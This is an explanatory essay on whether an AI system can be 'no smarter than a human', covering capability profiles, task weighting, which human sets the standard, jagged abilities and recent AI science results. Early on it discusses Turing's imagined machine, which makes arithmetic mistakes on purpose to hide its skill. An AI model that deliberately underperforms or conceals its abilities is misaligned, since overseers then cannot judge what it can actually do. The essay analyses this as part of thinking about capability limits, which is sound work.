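# What it means for an AI system to be "no smarter than a human", and why intelligence is hard to limit

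## What does "no smarter than a human" mean?

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety propose building systems that are "no smarter than a human", meaning capable enough to do useful intellectual work but within the range of ability that people are used to dealing with. The phrase needs some care because AI systems don't have the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as people. A chess program can beat every living player and be unable to do anything else. People use the phrase, and the similar term "human-level AI", to mean several different things, and a system can fit one meaning but not another.

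The difficulty predates the proposal. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In his sample questions and answers, the imagined machine declines to write a sonnet, and when asked to add 34957 to 70764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621.

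The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error where it occurs, but it may well be deliberate. Later in the paper he considers the objection that an interrogator could expose any machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic, and he replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. He also notes that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at sums. A machine therefore has to hide some of its skill at arithmetic to pass for human.

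Hiding an ability does not remove it. A system's *capability* at a task is what it can achieve under stated conditions, such as how much time, which tools and how many attempts it has. The machine that types 105621 after half a minute is still capable of adding correctly and much faster, but the interrogator cannot tell this from the answers. An *upper limit*, or bound, is a level of capability that people can rely on a system not to exceed. Human-looking answers do not establish an upper limit, since Turing's machine would add perfectly as soon as its programmer removed the deliberate mistakes.

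A *capability profile* lists a system's capabilities across many tasks, rather than giving one overall score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same tests in ten areas, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and recording what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each area. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ.) A profile is *jagged* if the system performs far above human level on some tasks and below it on others.

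These profiles leave out the *method of reasoning*, meaning the steps and representations a system uses to reach an answer. Burnell and colleagues omit it intentionally because they want to measure what a system accomplishes and stay neutral about how. Turing had already allowed that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this a very strong objection to his game, but set it aside because the objection would not matter if a machine could still play the game well.

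### Three readings of the phrase

In June 2023 Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that his company's research aimed to build systems "as smart as humans and no smarter". The host, Spencer Greenberg, said he did not understand what that meant. The computer Deep Blue was already superhuman at chess in the 1990s, and ChatGPT had been trained on more text than any human has read. Leahy agreed that the wording was perhaps not good and suggested saying instead that the system "solves problems the way humans solve them".

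"No smarter than a human" can be read in three ways. On the *every-task reading*, which Greenberg used, the system does not beat the human standard at any task. On the *overall reading*, it may win at some tasks, as long as a combined measure of all of them puts it no higher than a person. This is probably what most people have in mind when they call one person smarter than another. On the *method reading*, which Leahy turned to in reply, the system has to reason as people do, and its scores matter only indirectly.

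A pocket calculator shows how much these readings differ. It adds ten-digit numbers instantly and without error, which no person can do, so it fails the every-task reading. A reader commenting on *taboo human level intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that a calculator is superhuman at narrow arithmetic but worse than a person at almost every other cognitive task. Its overall score is therefore tiny, and it easily passes the overall reading. It arguably comes close to passing the method reading too, since a simple calculator adds digit by digit and carries, much as schoolchildren learn to.

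Taken literally, the every-task reading rules out calculators and every other ordinary computer. Designers could meet it only by handicapping the machine, as Turing imagined. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, recommend a similar approach. They call an AI "artificially stupid" at a task when its makers have deliberately limited it to match human ability there, and they want an AGI that is no more capable than an average person. They also point out that designers would need to know a lot about human limits. A complete specification would have to cover which questions a person can answer in a given time and which answers people are likely to give. Anyone who had that specification could use it to pass Turing's test, so writing it is at least as hard as passing the test.

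*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the overall reading. It defines "smarter-than-human" AI as AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, even if top humans still win at a few tasks. If "no smarter than a human" means the opposite, the standard is fairly permissive. A system could beat all people at many tasks and still meet it, as long as it was not clearly ahead overall.

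The main example of the method reading is Leahy's own project, cognitive emulation, a proposal to build AI that reasons in human-like, understandable steps. Conjecture describes the aim as systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Leahy told Greenberg that he expected such a system to be superhuman in some ways, for instance because it does not sleep. But later in the same conversation he made a strong claim about the limits of its capability, saying that if the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented some technology, a system of this type could not invent it either. Leahy hoped that restricting the system's method would also limit its capability, but this needs a separate argument, because solving problems the way humans do does not by definition imply such a limit.

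### "At least human" and "at most human"

Writers on the future of AI often use "human-level" to mean *at least* as good as a human at everything, which is very different from "no smarter than a human". AI Impacts (2014), a group that studies the future of AI, warned that the first machine to match people at every mental skill will be much better than people at many of them. Katja Grace (2015) explained why in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*. An AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, so by the time the slowest one reaches human level, others, such as arithmetic, will have passed it long before.

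*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the day it exists, because current models are already superhuman in many respects. Because they run on computers, the paper notes, today's language models can take in several books within seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. Developers working on such a system's weak points have no reason to remove these strengths.

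"At most human on everything" means that none of the system's skills exceeds human level, though any of them may fall below it. Let rᵢ be the system's score on task i divided by a person's score. A system is at least human on everything if the smallest rᵢ is 1 or more, and at most human on everything if the largest rᵢ is 1 or less. Both can hold only when every rᵢ equals 1, so the system would need exactly the human profile.

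There is little reason to expect an AI system to have the same pattern of abilities as a human. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities shaped by particular constraints and selective pressures, and argues that the most capable AI systems need not be strong and weak at the same tasks as humans.

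Some invented numbers make the gap concrete. Suppose a person scores 100 on each of three tasks and a system scores 300, 100 and 50. Suppose also, to keep things simple, that its developers can only make the whole system stronger or weaker in proportion. To get it to at least human on everything they must double it, which gives 600, 200 and 100. To get it to at most human on everything they must divide by three, which gives 100, 33 and 17. The doubled machine is superhuman at two tasks out of three, the reduced one is below human at two out of three, and the doubled machine is six times better at all of them. (Developers might instead cap only the strongest skill and get 100, 100 and 50. That is Trazzi and Yampolskiy's approach, and it works only if the cap holds and the other two skills do not depend on the capped one.)

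Every such comparison also depends on a list of tasks. The Effective Altruism Forum post *when human level is the wrong threshold for ai* adds to Grace's point by arguing that an AI that has just reached human level on a chosen set of skills will probably still be below it on a fair share of tasks outside that set.

AI Impacts considered a definition between the two extremes, a machine that is "competitive with a human", with some superhuman talents and some gaps. The group noted that people seldom use this definition, probably because "competitive" is hard to define meaningfully. For example, if it means that a company would pay more for the machine than for a worker, a microscope is already superhuman.

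### How the weights decide the overall score

The overall reading requires turning a profile into one number, usually with a weighted average. As an example, we can apply two different sets of task weights to the same system's scores of 300, 100 and 50.

| Task | Person's score | System's score | Contribution to system's total, equal weights | Contribution to system's total, weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 |
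| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 300 | 100 | 30 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 33.3 | 30 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 16.7 | 30 |
| Total | | | 150 | 90 |

The person's total is 100 under any weights that add up to 1. The system's total is 50 per cent higher than the person's with equal weights and 10 per cent lower with the other weights, although the system is the same in both columns. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, the system's lead over the person is 200w₁ − 50w₃, so the system scores higher unless task C counts for at least four times as much as task A. Task B doesn't affect the lead because the system and the person score the same on it.

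The result also depends on how the scores are combined and which scale is used. Taking the median of the three scores instead of the average gives 100, which would rate the system as exactly human-level. On the percentile scale of Burnell and colleagues, a system that beats everybody in the sample gets the top score whether it wins narrowly or by a factor of a thousand, so a huge lead on one task counts for less than it would in raw points.

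*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition, because there is no canonical distribution of tasks and no agreed way to aggregate abilities. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) connects the problem with contradictory headlines about AI against humans. Benchmarks mix many capabilities, and evaluators then compare the result with a single "human" average. The paper proposes a separate scale for each capability, tied to the whole distribution of human performance. Separate scales preserve the differences between a system's capabilities, but they do not give the yes-or-no answer that "no smarter than a human" requires.

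D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, describe the same pattern in the word "healthier". Suppose Bill has great muscles and bones but a mediocre heart, and Suzy's muscles and bones are somewhat worse than his. Imagine a long series of Suzys, each with a slightly better heart than the last. The first is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but there is no clear point where this changes, because there are several acceptable ways of weighing hearts against bones. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that comparisons of this sort are often vague. "Smarter" is not among their main examples, but it seems to behave the same way. A system that beats a person on every task is ahead under any positive weights, and one that loses on every task is behind. The comparison can be vague only when the system is better at some tasks and worse at others, as AI systems are.

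One could hope that mathematics would supply the right weights. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they defined the intelligence of an agent π as a weighted sum of its performance over all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the agent's expected reward in environment ν, and w(ν) is that environment's weight. Simpler environments, those that a shorter program can describe, get more weight. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in (formally, on the choice of a reference machine). Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

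Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on this measure. They proved that a different choice of weights can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or bring the score of any computable policy, however foolish, arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their main method is to put most of the weight on an environment that gives no further reward to any agent that departs from a chosen policy even once. Leike and Hutter call the resulting measure "entirely subjective".

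These weights are too contrived for a real test, and Legg and Hutter had found that the ranking of some simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of reference machine. So sensible people might not disagree wildly about which systems are smarter than a human. But the theorem does show that the formal definition cannot settle the question for them, and that someone has to choose the weights for a reason.

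Conjecture's case for the limit is that people have long experience of building broadly safe and beneficial arrangements out of participants with human abilities, and that laws and social mechanisms assume the limits of those abilities. An AI within the same limits would fit into existing institutions. A commenter on Conjecture's post was unconvinced, and cited the companies racing one another to build AI as evidence that people do not know how to make human-level organisations safe either. If the purpose is to fit AI into existing institutions, the tasks that should weigh most in the comparison with humans are those where institutions depend on nobody being too good. Superhuman skill at finding loopholes could upset much of tax law, for example, so it should weigh more than superhuman chess, which upsets no law.

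## Which human, with which tools, sets the standard?

Even after people agree on the tasks and their weights, they still have to choose which human to compare the system with, because "a human" can mean people of very different ability. A chess program that plays like a good club member is far better than the average adult and about as good as other club members, but it has no chance against Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest player ever.

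Tools change the result too. Most adults cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but they can do it slowly on paper and almost instantly on a computer. A machine that multiplies perfectly is therefore superhuman compared with a person without tools, but not compared with a person who has a computer. Genewein and colleagues call the human standard a moving target because people become more capable as their technology and education improve. They point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. To rule this out, their definition of superintelligence compares the system with large groups of experts who may use only the technology and learning available in 2010.

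The same problem affects anyone who wants to set an upper limit. If the limit is "no smarter than a person with a computer", and the computer can run the latest AI, then every new AI release raises the limit. To keep the limit fixed, they have to specify a date or a list of permitted tools.

The time allowed can reverse the result. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites tests of research engineering from 2024 and 2025 in which AI models scored four times as high as human experts in two-hour sprints, but only half as high on projects of 32 to 48 hours. Newer models would probably do better on both, but the length evaluators choose could still decide whether the AI or the human scores higher.

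*The Relativity of AGI* builds these choices into its formal definition of AGI. Anyone who claims that a system is an AGI has to specify a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance and a budget. The budget covers computing power, memory, examples, time and tool use. The paper objects that "human level" has no such budget, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools.

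### Who the published definitions have in mind

The mathematician I. J. Good set an early and very demanding standard in the 1960s, when he described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) still uses this definition for superintelligence. It compares the machine with the best person at each activity, so with Magnus Carlsen in chess and with someone else in mathematics.

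Some well-known definitions of AGI don't specify which human is the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* collects several of them, including OpenAI's, which requires systems to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". No individual can do all of that, so his wording seems to refer to people collectively.

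Other definitions use several levels. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the first level for general-purpose AI is average human ability, the second is expert ability on most tasks, and the third is expert ability or better on roughly all intellectual tasks. The essay lists "AGI" as a name for all three, qualified as weak, partial and full. Superintelligence, the highest level, outperforms humanity's collective expertise.

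The best-known ladder is probably the "Levels of AGI" framework, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, a "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The word "skilled" matters a lot here. Suppose that a fraction q of adults has some skill, and that all of them are better at the task than everyone who lacks it. Somebody who is ahead of a fraction p of the skilled adults is then ahead of this fraction of all adults:

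1 − q(1 − p)

The median skilled adult (p = 0.5) is ahead of 99.5 per cent of all adults if one adult in a hundred has the skill, but is only the median adult if everybody has it.

Genewein and colleagues overlook this difference when they define AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks and equate that with the Competent level. The two standards are roughly the same for things that nearly everyone can do, such as following a conversation. They differ widely for contract law, because the median human knows far less about it than the median contract lawyer.

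*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues set requirements for future tests but did not supply the tests, and that how percentiles map to levels is still unsettled. In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the framework for classing every system as either "narrow" or "general", and proposed five degrees of generality for AI agents instead.

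Psychologists have their own definition of general intelligence, based on how people perform across many different tests, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that the debate about AGI has mostly gone on without it. An exception is the definition by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, who ask whether an AI can match the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". They rely on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on human test scores. From it they take ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. A score of 100 means AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models:

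| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's 57 per cent in the last row measures how much of an educated adult's range the system covers. It does not mean that GPT-5 was 57 per cent as smart as an educated adult, because the score leaves out how far a system goes beyond that range. No ability can earn more than ten points, so a system that solves problems far beyond any educated adult gets the same ten points for mathematics as one that only just keeps up. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current systems are narrower than educated people overall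 but "far smarter" on some specific tasks. A system could score 90 by being superhuman at nine abilities and unable to store new memories. The score is therefore a reasonable test of whether a system is at least human at everything, but a low score is not evidence that the system is no smarter than a human.

To compare these standards, imagine a system that does every job exactly as well as the median person who does that job for a living.

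| Human standard | Where the imaginary system stands |
| --- | --- |
| Median adult (AGI for Genewein and colleagues) | Far above on professional tasks |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Above on specialist knowledge, which their tests mostly leave out |
| Median skilled adult ("Competent") | Level |
| 90th percentile of skilled adults ("Expert") | Below |
| Best person at each activity (Good) | Below |

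So the same system is above, at and below human level. No living person could do everything it does, because nobody is a competent surgeon, tax lawyer, translator and structural engineer at once. Genewein and colleagues consider a slightly stronger system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks but never above it. They say it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

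### One person or several?

A model by Imas and colleagues helps show how a system can surpass any individual human even if, for every task, some human is better at it. They built the model to study how AI might change companies. In their opening example, each worker has a score for coding and a score for writing. Workers also have a third score, for how well they coordinate with others, which we can assume here is about average for everyone. A coder scores (9, 1) and a writer scores (1, 9).

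The example assumes that a firm's weaker skill holds it back. It therefore averages each skill over the workers and combines the two averages, a and b, with the harmonic mean:

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

A coder or a writer working alone gets 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each has average skills of (5, 5) and gets 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain from combining different people "mosaic intelligence".

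An AI with the scores (7, 7) would code worse than the coder and write worse than the writer. But no mix of coders and writers averages (7, 7), because the two averages always add up to 10. A team needs three coders for every writer to average 7 in coding, and it then averages only 3 in writing. The AI gets L = 7, and the best human team gets 5.

Such a system has no obvious label. In Imas and colleagues' opening example, a "minimal AGI" matches or exceeds the average lone human without exceeding the best human on every task, and the (7, 7) system qualifies. In the general version of their model, a minimal AGI has to lie within the range that mixes of people can reach, and a superintelligence has to dominate that whole range. The (7, 7) system meets neither requirement, because it is outside the human range but the coder is still better at coding and the writer is still better at writing.

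The result depends on the strong assumption that skills are averaged, so the coder's bad writing lowers the team's performance even when a good writer is available. Towards the end of the paper, Imas and colleagues consider a version in which firms give each worker the task that suits them best. The coder then does all the coding and the writer does all the writing, so the pair gets 9, while two copies of the AI, one on each task, get 7. The AI therefore beats the pair when everyone has to do some of both tasks, but loses when each person can do only the task they are best at.

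Even "the average human" is ambiguous in this example. The full population has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who help teams work together but score only (1, 1) on the two tasks. The coordinators pull the mean value of L for people working alone down to about 1.69, while everyone else gets 1.8. An AI that exactly matches this mean can count as a minimal AGI, although it does worse than twelve of the fourteen people.

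*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that one person can learn only a small subset of all domains, and that people can't easily transfer their skills to one another. An AI could, at least in theory, acquire the skills of many people. An AI with the scores (9, 9) would have only skills that some human already has, at the level that human has them. It would be no smarter than humans, in the plural, but much smarter than any one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid the plural standard, saying that their well-educated adult is not an aggregate of everything that educated people know.

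### Is human ability the wrong yardstick?

*Human ≠ AGI* argues that human-level AI differs from AGI, whichever person sets the standard, because humans are not fully general. On this view, people have only some of the capabilities that a truly general system would have, and there are domains in which they could not meaningfully take part. A system that matched a person at everything would therefore still fall well short of AGI.

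Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and their two co-authors make a similar case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is not good at chess compared with the best computers, and that writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. People consider him brilliant because humans in general are bad at chess and he is much less bad than the rest. They also argue that people think their own intelligence is general only because they cannot see their blind spots. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which means AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable.

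This is a reasonable complaint about human ability as the ultimate goal of AI research, but it has less force against human ability as a limit. People who want AI to be no smarter than a human want it to stay within a range that society has experience with. Carlsen's chess is at the top of that range, even if it is poor by computer standards. The proposed replacement also refers to humans twice, once for the level to exceed and once for which tasks are important, so it leaves open the question of which humans.

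Hassabis and Elon Musk objected to the claim that humans are not general. As Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors report it, the objection is that people who make this claim confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. On this view, the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer: it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis described brains as "extremely general". LeCun and his co-authors reply that real people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

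Both sides could be right, since Hassabis means what a brain could do with unlimited resources and his opponents mean what it can do in practice. The practical sense is the relevant one for an upper limit. A person with unlimited paper and time could work through every possible line of play and never make a mistake at chess. If that person set the standard, "no smarter than a human" would allow a perfect chess machine and almost any other machine.

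#### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They summarise it as the claim that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem itself is that any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, where a problem is a way of assigning values to a finite set of options and every problem counts equally. This holds provided that neither method examines the same option twice and that effort is measured only by the number of options examined.

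A small game shows why. Each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. A player may open two boxes and wins by finding at least one coin. Whichever box the player opens first, it holds a coin in four of the eight arrangements. In two of the other four, the second box opened holds a coin. Every strategy therefore wins in six of the eight arrangements, so a smarter player has no advantage.

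But suppose the player knows that whoever hides the coins always starts at the left, so the only possible arrangements are a coin in A, coins in A and B, or coins in all three. Opening A first now works every time, while opening C and then B fails whenever A holds the only coin. Starting with A is now the better strategy because the problems have a pattern.

The problems that people care about have patterns too, so the theorem does not stop one system from being better than another at all of them. It also does not apply directly to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simpler environments more weight instead of counting all environments equally. Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors also argue that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This is less of a problem if one skill, such as reading, helps with thousands of tasks, so that each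 task does not need its own share.

The paper uses these arguments against definitions that demand competence at literally anything computable. It also applies the point about finite resources to Morris and colleagues' definition, which requires AGI to match or exceed human levels on a wide range of tasks, and cites No Free Lunch again to argue that specialised systems will outdo general ones. Finally, it objects that human-level definitions are inconsistent because they call human abilities "general" when they are not. These objections all concern AGI as a goal. They do not count against "no smarter than a human" as a limit, because that phrase makes no claim about generality and does not require anybody to build a system that is good at everything.

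### Can a vague standard still be useful?

A standard can be vague and still work well most of the time. "Dark" has no sharp boundary, but everybody agrees that midnight is dark and noon is not. Where dusk causes difficulties, lawmakers can choose a precise time, such as half an hour after sunset, for drivers to turn on their headlights. Darkness doesn't really begin at that minute, but the rule is useful because drivers and police can both check it.

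Genewein and colleagues use loose definitions of AGI and superintelligence. They treat intelligence as a continuum and argue, roughly, that the exact thresholds matter little as long as the two are clearly far apart. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to discuss how AI might get from one to the other. Developers trying to reach human level can also manage without an exact threshold, since they mainly need to know whether they are getting closer.

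A limit requires somebody to decide when to stop. This is difficult because an AI system's skills can reach human level years apart, and in the meantime people can reasonably disagree about whether the system as a whole has reached it. Developers who want to continue can always point to a task where the system is still weak, or compare it with a more capable human.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that the term AGI is "not very useful" for policy because there is no clear point at which AI becomes AGI. It recommends watching for specific dangerous capabilities instead, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. *Human ≠ AGI* supports this approach, noting that an AI can be dangerous if it is better than humans in just a few strategic domains.

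Human comparisons such as "expert-level virology" are still useful for limits of this kind. That phrase names a task and a type of person, but not the tools or the time. A complete version might say that a system with internet access and eight hours must do no better on a particular set of virology problems than the median biology graduate under the same conditions. People could disagree about whether that is the right limit, but they could test whether a system had exceeded it.

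## Can a system beat humans at some tasks and still be no smarter overall?

Few people would call a chess engine smarter than a person, even though the best engines beat every living player. An engine can't read a letter, plan a meal or hold a conversation, so if "smarter" means smarter overall, its huge lead at chess counts for very little.

People treat good chess as a sign of intelligence in a human player, which is fairly reasonable. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a strong player is probably better than average at some other things too. Even a weak player can talk, read and find the way home. Nobody can infer other abilities like these from how well a chess engine plays.

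Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for AI. In remarks quoted by The Indian Express, he contrasted it with the human brain, where knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood.

Chess engines and calculators are easy cases because each has only one skill. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI, argued in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted that recent AI models are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others, but can also do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained them for. He called them "Jagged AGI". It is much less obvious whether systems like these are smarter than a person overall.

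### Is wide reading knowledge or intelligence?

Language models are clearly trained on more text than any person could read. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a collection contains 36 trillion tokens and a token averages three quarters of a word, for a total of 27 trillion words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about 214,000 years to read it all without a break. A collection a thousand times smaller would still take about 214 years.

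The amount of text a model was trained on overstates what it knows, because it does not retain everything in that text. Knowing a lot is also different from being intelligent. Somebody could memorise a medical textbook and still be hopeless at diagnosing patients. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues write in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026) that language models' factual knowledge vastly exceeds that of any individual human, while some of their other capabilities remain surprisingly limited.

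But knowledge affects what ordinary reasoning can achieve. Suppose biologists find that a soil fungus breaks down a certain wax, and engineers in another country report that the same wax clogs their filters. Anyone who reads both papers can see that the fungus might clean the filters. The inference is easy, but nobody will make it if neither group reads the other's work.

The number of possible connections between findings grows much faster than the number of findings. With n findings, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a specialist who knows 1,000 findings has about 500,000 pairs, and a reader who knows a million has about 500 billion. Nearly all of these pairs are useless, and a model won't necessarily connect two facts just because both were in its training text. Picking out the promising pairs takes judgment, but a model whose judgment is no better than a good scientist's could still find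 something that no scientist has found.

So a limit on capability has to take knowledge into account, whether or not we call knowledge intelligence. If a system could read without limit, it could reach conclusions that no individual could reach in a lifetime, even if a person could make each step of its reasoning.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a discovery that seemed to be of this kind. Its biologists had asked Claude to search a large database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own) searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down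 to the 20 most compelling. One agent then found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembles part of the microbial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

A trained biologist can notice a repeated sequence next to a gene, but the hard part is knowing where to look. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that the agents searched more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases. Anthropic estimated that this type of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

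A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team had not yet published its findings, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that the team had shared key findings with Claude in the process. He asked whether Claude had reasoned its way to the result or whether his own work had partly guided it. Anthropic answered that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

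Mestre could be right that his team was first even if Claude found the pattern independently. In that case, Claude matched a team of specialists in a field where most people would not know how to begin, but it did not find anything that humans could not. The importance of the finding is also unclear, because researchers have not established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes, and the work has not been peer reviewed. The episode is decent evidence that a very wide search combined with ordinary pattern-spotting can produce specialist-level results, but weak evidence that it can produce more than that.

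### Combining skills

A person who copies a chess engine's moves will also play superhuman chess, so it may seem unfair to count the engine as part of an AI system's ability but not as part of the person's.

An AI system that uses a chess engine as a separate program is similar to a person who uses one. Both have to recognise a chess problem, enter the position and make sensible use of the answer. With the engine, either can do things that the engine cannot do alone, such as coaching a beginner or writing a newspaper column about a championship game. The engine's skill improves the coaching and the column because the person or AI system, whose abilities are more general, decides when to use it.

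The owner of a library has access to the same text as a language model but needs to know what to look up, and the engineer with the clogged filters has no reason to open a book about soil fungi. A model that has learned from both books may make the connection as soon as the engineer describes the problem. A chess engine is also easy to take away from a person or disconnect from an AI system, while knowledge that a model acquired in training is much harder to remove.

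Protein design is an example of a general model using specialist tools. Adaptyv Bio, which tests proteins in the laboratory, describes how a general model interprets the goal and plans the work, while specialist models predict protein structures and design new proteins. Anthropic had two Claude models design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that outside laboratories found working binders for 14 of the 15 targets.

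pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* adds some comparisons with people. When the models handled all 15 targets in one session, 26.7 and 22.6 per cent of their designs worked. The rate rose to 35.1 per cent when each target had its own session, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in typical design campaigns. For most targets, Claude also did better than the entrants in design contests. However, it had access to the entries in four of the six contests, though with instructions not to use them. It is also hard to tell how much of the success came from Claude's planning and how much from the specialist tools.

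Several jagged models can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) gave models 155 open-ended scientific questions and had them keep suggesting ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Different models were strong in different sciences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did better on condensed matter physics than on nanoscience. Combinations of models produced more valid ideas than any single model. The test did not measure whether the ideas would work, and the models were already old when the paper was published.

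#### Weak skills can hold back strong ones

How much a superhuman skill helps depends on whether it can make up for weaker ones. Prunty and colleagues have a formula for this. For each ability that a task needs, they take the system's level minus the level the task demands, and call the difference m. They then combine the differences for all K abilities into one number:

z = −(1/τ) · log[(1/K) · Σ exp(−τm)]

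The full formula also has a constant, set to zero here. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When τ is close to 0, z is the average of the differences, so strengths make up for weaknesses. When τ is very large, only the weakest ability matters. Prunty and colleagues use τ = 1, which is between these extremes.

Suppose a task needs three abilities, and a system exceeds the required level by 4 on two of them but falls short by 2 on the third. Its developers could either double the margin on one of the strong abilities or improve the weak one.

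| Differences | Chance of success if strengths compensate | Chance with τ = 1 | Chance if only the weakest ability matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 4, −2 | 88% | 29% | 12% |
| 8, 4, −2 | 97% | 29% | 12% |
| 4, 4, 1 | 95% | 88% | 73% |

With τ = 1, doubling the lead barely changes the chance of success, while fixing the weakness triples it. Prunty and colleagues chose this value because it worked well at recovering the known profiles of simulated systems. They have not tested whether real tasks behave this way, and some tasks surely let strengths make up for weaknesses more than others do.

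Mollick (2025) makes a similar point without the mathematics in *The Shape of AI*. He uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system, and argues that solving such a problem can make many new capabilities available at once.

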